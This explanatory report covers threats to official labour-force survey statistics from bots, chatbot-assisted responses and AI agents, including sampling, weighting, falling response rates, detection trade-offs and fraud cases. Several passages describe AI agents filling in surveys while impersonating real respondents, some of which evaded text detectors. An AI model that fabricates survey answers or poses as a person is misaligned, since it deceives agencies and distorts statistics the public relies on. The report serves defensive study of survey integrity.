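# Protecting official survey statistics from bots and AI-generated responses

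## Survey statistics and the kinds of automated answer

Official statistics are figures that government statistical agencies produce about a country, such as its unemployment rate or the share of its people without health insurance. Many come from household surveys, in which an agency picks a sample of homes, usually from a list of addresses, and asks the people who live there the same questions. For decades interviewers asked these questions at the door or by telephone, but agencies increasingly let people answer on a web page, where nobody sees who is typing. A program can fill in the form, or a person can copy each question into a chatbot and paste back the reply. Protecting the statistics means keeping these answers out, finding the ones that get in, and working out how much the undetected ones have changed the published figures.

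### From an address to the unemployment rate

The Current Population Survey (CPS) is the US government's monthly survey of work and joblessness. The Census Bureau collects the answers and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the results. The survey is best known for the national unemployment rate, which fell to 4 percent in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). (The job count in that headline comes from a separate survey of employers.) The Federal Reserve watches the rate when setting interest rates, and businesses use the data when deciding whether to hire, according to *Federal Statistics* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress.

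The survey starts from the Master Address File, the Census Bureau's permanent list of the places where people live. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Redesign of the Sample for the Current Population Survey* describes how the sample is drawn in two stages. Statisticians first divide the country into 1,983 areas, each a county or a group of neighboring counties, and choose 863 of them. They always include the most populous areas. They choose the others at random within groups of similar areas, giving areas with more people a higher chance of selection. Within the chosen areas, the Census Bureau then draws enough individual addresses to yield about 60,000 eligible households. The result is a probability sample, which means that addresses are drawn at random from a list and statisticians know each one's chance of selection.

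The Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2018 handbook chapter *Current Population Survey* gives the example of a state where the sample must include 1 household in every 3,000. If an area in that state had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, the Census Bureau samples 1 address in 300 within it, because 1/10 × 1/300 = 1/3,000.

Suppose one of those addresses belongs to Ms. Jenkins and her teenage daughter Katherine Marie, two fictional people from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment*. They did not volunteer, and a neighbor who wanted to take part could not. If their first month is January, an interviewer contacts them every month through April, then again in the same four months a year later. The first interview usually takes place in person and most of the later ones by telephone, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CPS Response Rates*. The survey does not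 yet have a web form that the family could have a program fill in, though the two agencies are developing one.

The interviewer lists who lives in the home and then asks about one week, usually the one that includes the 12th of the month. The interviewer asks Ms. Jenkins whether her daughter Katherine did any work for pay, whether she was absent from a job, what she has done in the last four weeks to find work, and whether she could have started a job. Ms. Jenkins replies that Katherine has been thinking about looking but has made no specific effort that she knows of. The interviewer does not ask whether Katherine is unemployed; software applies the official definitions to the replies and classifies her as "not in the labor force", the category for people who neither have a job nor are looking for one. If Katherine had sent one application and been free to start, she would have counted as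 unemployed. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labor force, which is the employed plus the unemployed.

So one person's answer on behalf of another determines the category, and weighting then multiplies it. A respondent's weight is the number of people in the population they represent. It starts from the chance of selection, so an address drawn at 1 in 3,000 initially represents 3,000 addresses. Statisticians then raise the weights of households that answered to make up for those that did not. (The response rate, which is completed responses as a share of the eligible units selected, has fallen a long way.) Finally, they adjust the weights until the sample matches independent population figures by age, sex, race, Hispanic ethnicity and state.

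As an example of that last step, suppose half the adults in a town are under 45, but only 40 of the 100 people who answer a survey are. Each younger respondent gets a weight of 50/40, or 1.25, and each older one 50/60, or about 0.83. If 4 of the younger people and 3 of the older ones are jobless, the raw share is 7 percent and the weighted share is 7.5 percent. Weights correct an imbalance in who answered, but they don't correct false answers and can magnify their effect, since a program posing as a 30-year-old in that town counts as 1.25 people.

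The multiplier is far larger in the real survey. According to BLS's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026), one CPS respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from about 2,100 twenty years ago, and a net change of fewer than 50 responses could move the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a margin of error that covers only sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of households. The bureau's *Employment Situation Technical Note* puts this margin at about plus or minus 0.3 percentage point for a month-to-month change when unemployment is around 6 percent, with 90 percent confidence. All other error is classed as nonsampling error, including that from respondents who can't or won't give correct information. Answers made up by a machine would belong there too. The full extent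 of nonsampling error is unknown, according to the 2018 handbook chapter, so a survey could include many fabricated answers without any change in its published margin.

### Who gets to answer

Most of the evidence about bots and chatbots in surveys comes from surveys designed quite differently from the CPS. In an opt-in panel, people sign themselves up to take surveys, usually for pay. Much of social science uses Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), two online marketplaces where researchers pay people for small tasks, as opt-in panels. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, credit such platforms with a revolution in behavioral research because they supply varied participants quickly and in large numbers. An open-link survey is even less restricted, since anyone with the web address can complete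 it. Researchers use open links for their reach. AIhub's *how the internet and its bots are sabotaging scientific research* (2025) describes how internet recruitment let scientists include poorer people, and rural people who lived hours from a laboratory.

Both are non-probability samples. Researchers don't know each person's chance of being included, so they can't use it to calculate weights and have to hope that adjusting for age, sex and so on is enough. This may matter little for an experiment that compares two groups of participants, but it matters a great deal for a national unemployment rate, which is why governments pay for address lists and interviewers.

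Government does use volunteers for some purposes. BLS lists crowd-source testing among the steps it took to adapt the CPS questionnaire for the web. In 2020 an online study by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, reported that Americans were drinking bleach to ward off COVID-19. Attempts to replicate the finding turned up serious problems with the data, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. The article blames most bad data on poor methods and on people who lie about who they are. Leib Litman, who co-wrote one of the replications, co-founded CloudResearch, which supplies online participants. Lying to get into a survey is an old problem and separate from automation, though the two can look alike in a data file.

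Selecting households by address makes mass fraud harder. One person with a script can submit a thousand false responses to an open-link survey in an afternoon, but would need a thousand selected addresses to do the same to a household survey. However, the address list controls only which homes may answer, and gives no assurance about who or what completes an online questionnaire inside the home. Automated answers differ in how much of the answering a person still does.

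### What counts as an automated answer

The oldest kind of automated answer comes from the scripted bot, a program that fills in forms by fixed rules without understanding the questions. Such a bot might open a paid survey two hundred times, click a random option on every line and paste a stock sentence into the comment box. An attention check, which is a question with a known right answer, such as an instruction to tick "disagree", will usually catch it. Rilla and colleagues describe these earlier bots as less sophisticated and easier to detect than what followed.

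In an AI-assisted response, a person gets a chatbot to write or choose the answer and then submits it. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) asked 250 people on Prolific and MTurk about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They also recorded paradata (data on how each person filled in the form), such as keystrokes, pasting and switching between browser tabs. From these data, they estimated the frequency of AI-assisted responses at under 10 percent on Prolific and over 80 percent on MTurk, though they could not confirm any individual case.

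*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) distinguishes two uses of chatbots that a single count of AI-assisted responses would combine. In revision, the chatbot polishes what the person wrote and keeps the opinion. In full generation, it invents an answer from the question alone. The difference should be sharper in a labor force survey. If a mother is asked whether her daughter applied for a job last month, a chatbot has no information about that and no prose to polish. It can either help the mother understand the question, which is harmless and perhaps even useful, or make up an answer.

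In *AI Threats to Official Statistics*, Johnson and Williams suggest that a household might want its survey answers made up to meet a legal obligation to respond, which some government surveys impose, or to collect the money that others offer for taking part. They cite no household that has done this.

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that reads and completes a questionnaire by itself. Its answers, like those of a scripted bot, are automated responses. In the simplest case, a person only has to give it the link. None of Xu and Malkin's participants did this, but agents that operate a web browser were not yet widely available when the data were collected. The two researchers therefore tested agents from Claude, Gemini and Perplexity themselves, and found that they often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys not intended for them. This was the default behavior of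 a few products, and agents given different instructions behave differently. Wang and colleagues had an agent answer three entire surveys as particular real respondents, using a written description of each person's style, mood and seriousness. The usual detectors of machine-written text did little better than chance on its answers.

The case that applies most directly to official statistics is a resident who has an AI agent answer the survey. An agency that moves a survey online typically sends each selected address an invitation code that opens the questionnaire. A resident who gives the code to an agent does not bypass any access control, because both the address and the code are real.

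The remaining kind of automated answer would come from an agent that signs up to a panel, keeps an identity there and takes survey after survey with no person involved. No one has documented an example. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) complain that warnings about AI in surveys don't separate this case from two others. They call the three cases LLM-assisted responding (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot), simple agentic completion, and ecosystem-embedded autonomous completion. They argue that an agent in a panel would have to build up a credible account history and pass checks on devices and long-run behavior, and that the studies they criticize never tested whether one can. One of the five works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* rejected the piece. Their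 distinction is still useful, whether or not they are right about how common AI agents are. A household survey has no panel accounts to open, so its nearest equivalent would be one operator who gets hold of many invitation codes.

Rilla and colleagues classify the same problems by their effect on research. Partial mediation covers people who use a model for some of the task, such as translation or wording. Full delegation covers agents that do all of it. They treat the two as a continuum with no clear cutoff, which seems right, since a person who pastes in every answer from a chatbot without reading it has delegated nearly everything. Their other category, spillover, covers people who answer without AI but change their behavior because they expect it to be present, as when a participant in a strategy game suspects that the other player is a machine and stops cooperating. Household surveys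 have no other player, but Johnson and Williams describe something close to spillover when they warn that AI-generated calls and texts make it harder for the public to trust a genuine request from a statistical agency.

| Kind of answer | Who fills in the form | Rothschild and colleagues | Rilla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | A program with fixed rules | Outside their split | An older, simpler threat |
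| AI-assisted response | A person, with a chatbot's help | LLM-assisted responding | Partial mediation |
| AI agent given a link | The agent, once a person starts it | Simple agentic completion | Full delegation |
| AI agent with its own panel account | The agent, with no person involved | Ecosystem-embedded autonomous completion | The far end of full delegation |

*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review in a psychology methods journal, uses the same three pathways and ranks settings by risk. Tasks with a lot of writing are the riskiest, browser-based psychology experiments are an emerging worry, and supervised or identity-vetted studies are the safest. The CPS as it runs today, with an interviewer on the line, belongs with the safest. An online household survey is harder to place. It asks for little writing and the agency knows the address, but nobody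 supervises the answers, and the address doesn't show who gave them.

Researchers openly use language models to simulate respondents and predict what a real sample might say. These synthetic respondents are outside the scope of this report. The technique is commonly called "silicon sampling", and Johnson and Williams use that name when they describe how a household could fabricate its answers. The technology may well be identical in both cases, but a researcher who generates a synthetic sample knows that no one was interviewed.

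### Two numbers for judging a test

An evaluation of any method for detecting automated responses needs two numbers: the detection rate, which is the share of automated responses the method flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of genuine human responses it flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses come from AI agents, and a test has a detection rate of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. It would flag 16 of the 20 automated responses and 49 of the 980 human ones. An agency that deleted every flagged response would therefore remove about three genuine responses for each automated one.

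A stricter threshold wrongly flags fewer people but also catches fewer agents. Wang and colleagues' own method caught 27.7 percent of agent-completed surveys at a false-positive rate of 5 percent, and 15.5 percent at a rate of 1 percent. Among the 1,000 responses above, that means catching five or six agents and wrongly flagging 49 people, or catching three agents and wrongly flagging ten. The method also needs several written answers from each respondent, which a questionnaire made up mostly of yes-or-no questions doesn't provide.

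Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports much better scores for a tool made by Prolific, in a study that Prolific paid for. The tool flagged all 125 surveys that chatbots had completed and none of the 124 that humans had. But 124 people is a small enough sample that, by the usual 95 percent standard, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 2.4 percent. At that rate, the tool would wrongly flag about 950 genuine households in a survey with 40,000 responding households.

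## Falling response rates and the move to online questionnaires

Far fewer households answer official surveys than a decade ago, which is a large part of why statistical agencies are moving questionnaires to the web. The decline also means that agencies can hardly spare the genuine households that a detection test would wrongly flag.

### The American and British figures

The CPS is voluntary and takes about ten minutes a month, according to BLS. Its response rate was 90 percent in 2013. *More than Missing Data* (Miller and Pitts, 2026), an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, reports that the rate then fell by a little over one percentage point a year, to 82 percent in February 2020. It dropped to 70.2 percent early in the pandemic and recovered to 79 percent by September 2020. After that it fell by more than two points a year, and it went below 70 percent in 2024.

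The federal government shut down in the fall of 2025, and the Census Bureau collected no CPS data for October. It also sent no advance letters to households due to join the survey in November. Between September and November the response rate fell by almost five points to 64 percent, the lowest in recent history according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?*. In February 2026 it was still three points below September, at about 66 percent.

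That partial recovery may not last. Households that had joined before the shutdown were answering more often than the earlier trend predicted, which hid lower response rates among newer households. Of the 13 monthly response rates Miller and Pitts could observe for groups that joined after the shutdown, 12 were below trend. The older groups will all have left the sample by January 2027.

The response rate of the British equivalent, the Labour Force Survey, fell much further. It was 47.9 percent in April to June 2013, 21.0 percent in the same months of 2022 and 14.6 percent in those of 2023, according to the *Review of experimental Labour Market Statistics* by the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), the UK's watchdog for official statistics. Interviewers had stopped visiting homes at the start of the pandemic and worked by telephone instead. Renters and people born abroad became especially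 unlikely to answer.

Published accounts put the survey's lowest response rate anywhere from 13 to 14.6 percent, mostly because they refer to different quarters. The 14.6 percent figure is for April to June 2023. The rate for July to September was 12.7 percent, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which runs the survey, but OSR wrote its review before that figure came out. ONS suspended its estimates from the survey in October 2023.

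The response rate also depends on which households are counted as responding. When a household answers in one quarter but not the next, ONS can carry its earlier answers forward, which is a form of imputation (filling in missing data with a best guess). For January to March 2026, ONS reports a response rate for Great Britain of 25.1 percent without the 4,299 households whose answers were carried forward, and 28.8 percent with them.

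| Survey | Period | Response rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Current Population Survey | 2013 | 90% | Miller and Pitts |
| | February 2020 | 82% | Miller and Pitts |
| | September 2020 | 79% | Miller and Pitts |
| | November 2025 | 64% | Brookings |
| UK Labour Force Survey, without imputed households | April to June 2013 | 47.9% | OSR |
| | April to June 2023 | 14.6% | OSR |
| | July to September 2023 | 12.7% | ONS |
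| | October to December 2024 | 19.6% | ONS |
| | January to March 2026 | 25.1% | ONS |

The British response rate has doubled since 2023, which ONS attributes to larger payments to respondents and more interviewers. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that the public has become twice as willing to take part. ONS also selected more addresses, which raises the number of responses without raising the rate. The dataset for early 2026 held 80,078 people, compared with 44,238 at the low point and about 84,000 at the end of 2019. The survey therefore has nearly as many people as before the pandemic, but a smaller share of the households it approaches agree to take part.

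The Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey (CPS) 2023 Modernization Efforts* shows that the response rate of Canada's labor force survey also fell between 2018 and 2023, even though the survey is mandatory.

### Why people stopped answering

The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives three main reasons for nonresponse in the CPS: people worry about privacy, interviewers can't reach them, or nobody is free to talk when an interviewer does reach them. In early 2026, 16,127 households in Great Britain did not respond to their first approach from the Labour Force Survey. About 49 percent refused outright, and interviewers never reached another 37 percent.

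Some of the difficulty in contacting people comes from devices they use to keep strangers away. Douglas Williams, a survey methodologist at BLS, mentions spam filters, caller ID and doorbell cameras. He considers technology a likely cause of the steep decline in response rates over the past decade but says it is hard to single out any one reason (Schneider 2023, *Privacy worries and online scams are making it harder*).

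Fear of fraud also affects people who do answer the phone. In March 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had to issue an alert telling the public that the American Community Survey was genuine. The response rate for this survey, the Census Bureau's largest, fell from 97.6 percent in 2011 to 85.3 percent in 2021. An Illinois police department employee whose job included warning elderly people about scams was among those who commented under the alert that nobody should answer such invasive questions. Brookings adds that some people may distrust the government and worry that it could use their answers against them.

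AI-generated calls and texts may have worsened the decline in response rates, as Johnson and Williams warn. This is plausible because a letter that asks a household to visit a website and enter personal details looks a lot like a phishing attempt, and a language model can write a convincing imitation for almost nothing. But Johnson and Williams don't measure the effect, and it isn't visible in the response figures. The CPS response rate was already falling by more than two points a year from September 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, and Miller and Pitts describe the whole period from that month until the shutdown with a single straight line. In Britain the response rate rose during the years when AI-generated calls became common, though payments and extra interviewers could have masked some damage.

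### Why a low response rate is not proof of bias

Fewer responses make an estimate less precise. Twenty years ago, the Bureau of Labor Statistics needed one month of data to tell that a 0.18 percentage point change in the unemployment rate was statistically significant, and it now needs two, according to its 2026 report to Congress. This loss of precision is easy to calculate, and a larger sample would reverse it.

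Nonresponse bias is harder to deal with. It arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't in what the survey measures. Suppose 1,000 people in a town are working or looking for work, and 50 of them are unemployed, a rate of 5 percent. If 70 percent of both the employed and the unemployed answer a survey, it finds 35 unemployed people among 700, which is 5 percent. If only 30 percent of each group answers, it finds 15 among 300, which is also 5 percent. The lower response rate makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

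Now suppose that 700 people answer, but the unemployed are harder to reach and only 28 of them are included. The estimate is 4 percent, a full point too low, even though the response rate is 70 percent, as in the first survey. The size of the error depends on two things multiplied together:

bias = (share who did not answer) × (rate among those who answered − rate among those who did not)

Of the 300 people who didn't answer, 22 are unemployed, or about 7.3 percent, compared with 4.0 percent of those who did answer. So the bias is 0.30 × (4.0 − 7.3), or about −1 percentage point. A low response rate makes the first term large, but there is no bias if the two groups have the same unemployment rate.

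Weighting removes some of the bias. If the unemployed are underrepresented mainly because many are young and young people seldom answer, giving more weight to the young people who did answer brings the estimate back toward 5 percent. If unemployed people are less likely to answer than employed people of the same age, adjusting for age won't help.

For these reasons BLS warns that response rates "don't relate well to nonresponse bias", citing a 2008 meta-analysis by Groves and Peytcheva. Under federal standards, agencies should plan a study of nonresponse bias whenever they expect a response rate below 80 percent. The CPS response rate has been below that level most of the time since 2020.

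Such a study needs information about people who did not answer, usually from government records. *Building a clearer picture of the labour market* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026) describes how ONS linked Labour Force Survey respondents to payroll tax records and recalculated the weights so that the number of employees matched those records. This raised the estimated employment rate by 0.8 percentage points for early 2024, when the survey had only just begun to recover from a low of about 14,000 households in Great Britain. The new weights made little difference for 2025.

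The direction of the error also changed. According to ONS, the survey seemed to include too few employees in 2019, too many from mid-2020 to the end of 2021, and then too few again. Nobody could have predicted this from the fall in response alone. The researchers present the work as a proof of concept and do not treat the new figures as the true ones.

Payroll records show who has a job but not whether people without one are looking for work, so statisticians can't use them to check the number of unemployed people directly. The ONS adjustment changed the unemployment rate much less than the employment rate. That could mean the published unemployment rate was about right, or that tax records contain little information about it.

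The American evidence is mostly reassuring. GAO reports that studies by agency staff found that lower response had limited effects on the accuracy of the CPS. However, Brookings describes a study that compared CPS households with tax data and found no bias in income before the pandemic but an upward bias since 2020. This led the Census Bureau to release adjusted weights. Miller and Pitts cite Cai and Baker (2021), who found that people who report being unemployed or out of the labor force are more likely to be missing from later interviews. That would make the published unemployment rate slightly too low.

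Brookings also mentions an estimate that nonresponse bias may not appear until the response rate falls below 30 percent. This can only be a rough pattern across past surveys, because the formula doesn't change at 30 percent. The British survey's response rate has been below that level for several years.

### Why agencies are adding web questionnaires

Data collection is the most expensive part of the CPS. In its report to Congress, BLS calls the growth in this cost unsustainable because interviewers' pay, benefits and travel costs keep rising. Some respondents have also asked to answer on the web. The Census Bureau (2023) wants a web option to reach people who refuse other methods, slow the growth in costs and free interviewers for the hardest cases. The web would supplement interviewers, who would still collect much of the data (Census Bureau, 2024).

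It is less certain whether a web form persuades many people who would otherwise not answer. The best American evidence comes from the American Community Survey, which selects households by address, as the CPS does. The Census Bureau tested a web option there in 2011 and got more responses from the web with a paper follow-up than from paper alone. It introduced the option in 2013, and the web soon accounted for 55.7 percent of the forms that households completed themselves. Younger adults and households with a child under five were both more likely to answer online, but only the households with a child under five became significantly more likely to answer at all. Some of the people who used the web would have filled in the paper form anyway. The test compared the web with paper, so it doesn't show how a web form compares with a CPS interviewer.

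The two agencies that run the CPS plan to add a web option in 2027, GAO reported in June 2026. The timetable depends on funding. A field test in 2025 included 8,000 new households and 8,000 that had recently finished their eight months in the survey. The Census Bureau planned a smaller test for July to October 2026, according to the official notice quoted in The Census Project's *FRN for the Current Population Survey 2026 Field Test* (2026). In a draft letter, the Census Bureau (2026) asks returning households to log in with the email address or phone number they gave earlier.

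BLS wants to run an experimental CPS alongside the regular one for about 18 months before web responses count toward the official unemployment rate. The experiment would cover 45,000 households a month, and the whole plan would cost about $60 million a year. If the experiment began in January 2027, it would end in mid-2028, after the planned date for adding the web option. Officials at both agencies told GAO that recent funding constraints may delay full implementation.

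The experiment is needed because people may answer the same question differently on a screen. If a web form led more people to report a job search, the unemployment rate would rise, and nobody outside the agencies could tell whether the economy or only the questionnaire had changed. The agencies ran a parallel survey for the same reason before the last major CPS redesign, in 1994.

The experiment could not separate fabricated answers from this effect. It would compare a survey that includes web answers with one that relies on interviewers, and a gap between them could come from the wording, the kind of people who choose the web, or chatbots and AI agents. The design can detect a fairly large difference, 0.25 percentage point in the unemployment rate over two months of data, but a smaller distortion could go unnoticed.

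The Census Bureau plans a more radical change to the Survey of Income and Program Participation, which follows the same American households for several years, tracking changes in their incomes and use of government benefits. Interviewers have always run it in person or by phone. The Census Project's *Census Bureau Plans New SIPP Method Field Test* describes a proposal to make the web the main method and send interviewers only to some of the households that don't respond. The Bureau cites rising costs, fewer households agreeing to join and more dropping out later. It planned a web-only test for the summer of 2026 and a larger test in 2027 that would replace that year's national survey.

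### Britain's online-first survey

The UK has the most experience with an online-first labor survey, and much of it has been difficult. ONS put the first version of its Transformed Labour Force Survey online in March 2020 and hoped to publish figures from it in September 2023. But the questionnaire grew too long as ONS tried to meet every need the old survey served. According to an ONS technical paper, people gave up partway through, or answered for themselves and left out others in the home. This biased the estimates in complicated ways, even though the new survey had a larger sample.

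In the autumn of 2024, ONS invited 30,000 households in England to try shorter versions of its online survey. Households took 19 minutes on average instead of about 30, and the response rate was 2.6 percentage points higher than for the existing version. The share of respondents aged 16 to 24 rose from 5.7 to 6.9 percent. A QR code on the invitation letter probably accounts for some of the improvement.

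ONS then split the survey in two. The Core survey collects only the data needed for the headline labor statistics and should take about 15 minutes. It goes to 90,000 households a quarter, and ONS surveys 45,000 of them four more times. The Plus survey goes to another 90,000 households, once each, and covers wider subjects such as religion and trade union membership. Both start online, and ONS phones or visits some of the households that don't respond. The Core survey will replace the Labour Force Survey, and the Plus survey is meant to replace the Annual Population Survey, according to OSR's *Update report Labour Force Survey Transformation*.

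ONS originally aimed to switch its headline figures to the new survey in November 2026. By April 2026 the target had moved to 2027, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *After the Survey* (2026). Until the switch, the old survey, which uses interviewers, remains the source of the British unemployment rate.

### What the interviewer was doing

Much of what an interviewer does is hard to reproduce in an online questionnaire. In the CPS, interviewers ask follow-up questions when someone describes their job too vaguely to classify, and they choose the category that fits how a person says they have looked for work. *Cognitive Testing for an Internet Self-Response Mode of the Current Population Survey* (2025) makes the same point about the more complex questions, which need careful probing before a respondent can give a complete answer.

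In British trials, people often typed too little about their employer for the Office for National Statistics (ONS) to work out the industry, so it tried asking for the employer's name and address. About 10 percent of households quit the survey at that point. ONS has also tried a generative AI tool that reads what the respondent typed and asks for more detail, and it reports promising early results. If ONS adopts the tool, chatbots filling in the survey will sometimes be answering its follow-up questions.

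Interviewers also provide an incidental safeguard against automated responses. An interviewer at the door knows that a person is answering, and one on the phone hears a voice, pauses and perhaps other people in the background. Getting a machine to complete a web form takes far less effort than getting one through a phone interview.

Interviewers have always been only a partial safeguard. An interviewer knows that somebody in the home is answering, but often doesn't hear from the person the answers describe. In early 2026, other people answered for 36.6 percent of those aged 16 and over in the Labour Force Survey, and for 95.3 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds. Some interviewers invented interviews long before AI, and Johnson and Williams warn that AI tools now make this easier. The agencies guard against this by contacting some households a second time to check the original interview.

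The response rate becomes harder to interpret without an interviewer. Suppose a resident who would have ignored a knock at the door gives the web link to an AI agent, perhaps to collect the gift card offered in the 2026 field test. The agency records a completed questionnaire, and the response rate goes up. If the household had not responded, weighting could have partly made up for its absence, but now the agency gives a weight to a false answer.

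Both countries plan to keep using some interviewers. ONS already sends them to homes in underrepresented areas that have not responded, to encourage people to answer online or by phone. In the new survey, they will also offer to do the interview on the spot. ONS expects at most 10 percent of these visits to end in a face-to-face interview.

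## Which surveys automated respondents can reach

An agency can start with an exposure assessment of its survey, setting out who might send automated answers, how the answers would get in and what each one would cost the sender. The results differ greatly by survey design.

### Who would send automated answers

Money is the best-documented motive for automating survey responses. *Q&A: Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* (Pew Research Center, 2026) calculates that someone running five AI accounts on opt-in panels, each completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day, would make $30,000 a month. Pew, a US research organization, recruits its own panel by mailing letters to randomly chosen addresses. Members take fewer than two surveys a month, at an average of $11 each, so one who used an AI agent to answer them all would make about $22 a month. The $30,000 is hypothetical, since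 it assumes that the opt-in panels offer that many surveys and never close the accounts, but even $300 would be more than ten times what a member of Pew's panel could make.

A compulsory survey creates a different motive. Johnson and Williams imagine a household that has a chatbot invent its answers to meet the legal obligation. This would save the household perhaps 15 minutes, and it would gain nothing by doing it twice. That limits the damage any one household can do, but many households could independently do the same thing.

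Other people cheat for mischief or for a cause. *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), a review by NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, cites work on people who want to disrupt research or test their technical skills. It also cites a study in which removing payment did not stop all the fraud, because some participants had ideological aims.

Someone with a political aim might want to change an official figure such as the unemployment rate. Changing fewer than 50 CPS responses could shift the rate slightly, but an operator would first need access to about 50 selected people or homes. In the state described earlier, the Census Bureau samples 1 address in 300 within a chosen area, so finding 50 selected homes by chance would mean checking the mail at about 15,000 addresses. Once the survey is online, advertising for people willing to sell their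 access would take less work, but the agency would probably hear about it.

### The ranking

| Rank | Design | What a false response requires | Who could submit many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open-link survey that pays respondents | The web address | Anyone |
| 2 | Opt-in panel | An account that passes the company's checks | Anyone with several accounts |
| 3 | Online panel recruited by address | Membership, which starts with random selection | Nobody, but each member answers repeatedly |
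| 4 | Invitation-code survey | The code sent to a selected home | Someone who collects codes |
| 5 | Interviewer survey | A conversation with an interviewer, or a dishonest interviewer | A dishonest interviewer |

The biggest gap in the ranking is between the second design, in which respondents choose to take part, and the third, in which researchers select them. NORC considers probability samples much less vulnerable because they start from a list, use verified contact details and often require a PIN. NORC and Pew both run such surveys, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but it also follows from how the designs work. The order of the third and fourth designs is much less certain.

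### Open links

In 2019 researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Virginia Commonwealth University used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to recruit frequent e-cigarette users for a study of how they respond to regulation. Each participant who finished received a $10 gift code. Hardesty and colleagues (2024) report in *From Doubt to Confidence* that recruitment sped up unexpectedly and that someone left a voicemail alleging that a participant had collected several gift codes by fraud. The team had relied on a commercial tool to catch repeat entries, but people had got around it by clearing their browser cookies and using virtual private networks, which hide a computer's location.

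Only 363 of the 1,624 completed surveys, or 22.4 percent, were likely valid. If the team paid for all the rest, it lost about $12,600. The team rebuilt the survey with checks against personal records, but still found a cluster of suspicious responses that seemed to come from one person or a connected group. It then also required participants to send a photograph of the e-cigarette they used most. The study later completed five rounds of data collection.

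This happened three years before ChatGPT. Open-link surveys have had similar problems for two decades:

| Survey | Published | Responses | Judged fraudulent or removed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual behavior and risk | 2005 | | 11% | NORC |
| Ovarian cancer patients | 2020 | | 94.5% | Hardesty and colleagues |
| LGBTQ+ people | 2022 | | 61.8% | Hardesty and colleagues |
| US beekeepers | 2023 | 2,622 | 96% | NORC |
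| Experiences of abortion | 2024 | 981 in four hours | All but 3 | NORC |

The table overstates the usual rate of fraud, because researchers are more likely to write a paper about a survey that failed. The percentages count both bots and people who answered several times or lied about having cancer. They also depend on each team's rules for spotting fraud, which can remove genuine respondents.

NORC also cites a fall in usable responses from roughly 75 percent to 10 percent in recent years. The figure comes from the abstract of *AI-powered fraud and the erosion of online survey integrity* (Pinzón, Koundinya and colleagues, 2024), where it appears as background. The study itself tested fraud-detection methods on two agriculture surveys in California. The figure is best read as a description of how bad some open surveys have become, not as a measured trend, which would require tracking the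 same kinds of survey over time.

*Digital Deception*, a case study in *Ethics & Human Research*, allows a rough comparison over time. It describes a survey that worked in 2021 and that researchers tried to repeat in 2025. They added one safeguard after another, including CAPTCHA puzzles, limits on respondents' location and checks on their behavior, but bots kept getting in and the data were unusable.

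In *It's raining bots*, Canadian researchers Okrainec, Caven and Yang (2025) describe a national survey of healthcare providers that was also overrun with fraudulent responses, including written answers that they believe came from AI. They recommend better screening and safeguards within survey platforms. A more expensive alternative would be to draw a sample from professional regulators' registers and send each person a code.

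None of these failures could happen in the same way to a survey that accepts one response per selected address. They matter for official statistics when agencies use open links themselves.

### Opt-in panels and bogus respondents

An opt-in panel is somewhat harder to enter than an open link because respondents need an account, which the panel company can check. But an account also gives its holder a steady supply of paid surveys. NORC describes people who get past a survey's screening questions by hand and then let a bot finish it.

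In *Exploring the assumption that commercial online nonprobability survey respondents are answering in good faith*, published in Statistics Canada's journal, Kennedy, Mercer and Lau (2024) studied bogus responses, which they define as fraudulent, mischievous or otherwise insincere. In June and July 2021 they gave the same questionnaire to six samples of about 5,000 American adults each, three from opt-in panels and three from panels recruited mostly by address. They weighted all six samples in the same way and compared the results with 25 benchmarks from government surveys and records, on subjects such as smoking, health insurance and military service.

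For each question, they averaged the gaps between the panel's figure and the benchmark across all possible answers. For example, 11.1 percent of adults received food aid, but one opt-in panel put the share at 30.0 percent. "Yes" was therefore 18.9 points too high and "no" about as much too low, so the error for that question was about 18.9 points. They then averaged the errors over the 25 questions.

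| Measure | Benchmark | Panels recruited by address | Opt-in panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, all adults | | 3.0 points | 6.8 points |
| Average error, ages 18 to 29 | | 4.0 points | 11.6 points |
| Average error, ages 65 and over | | 3.1 points | 3.3 points |
| Average error, Hispanic adults | | 4.2 points | 11.5 points |
| Received food aid | 11.1% | 14.0–19.0% | 21.7–30.0% |
| Received workers' compensation | 0.4% | 1.3–2.9% | 7.6–11.8% |
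| Received at least three of four benefits | 0.1% | 0.8–1.4% | 5.9–9.0% |

The opt-in panels were nearly as accurate as the others for older people but very inaccurate for young and Hispanic adults. Their errors on benefits were all overestimates, with far too many people saying they received them. Either the panels had attracted some very unusual young people, or many respondents were answering yes to whatever they were asked.

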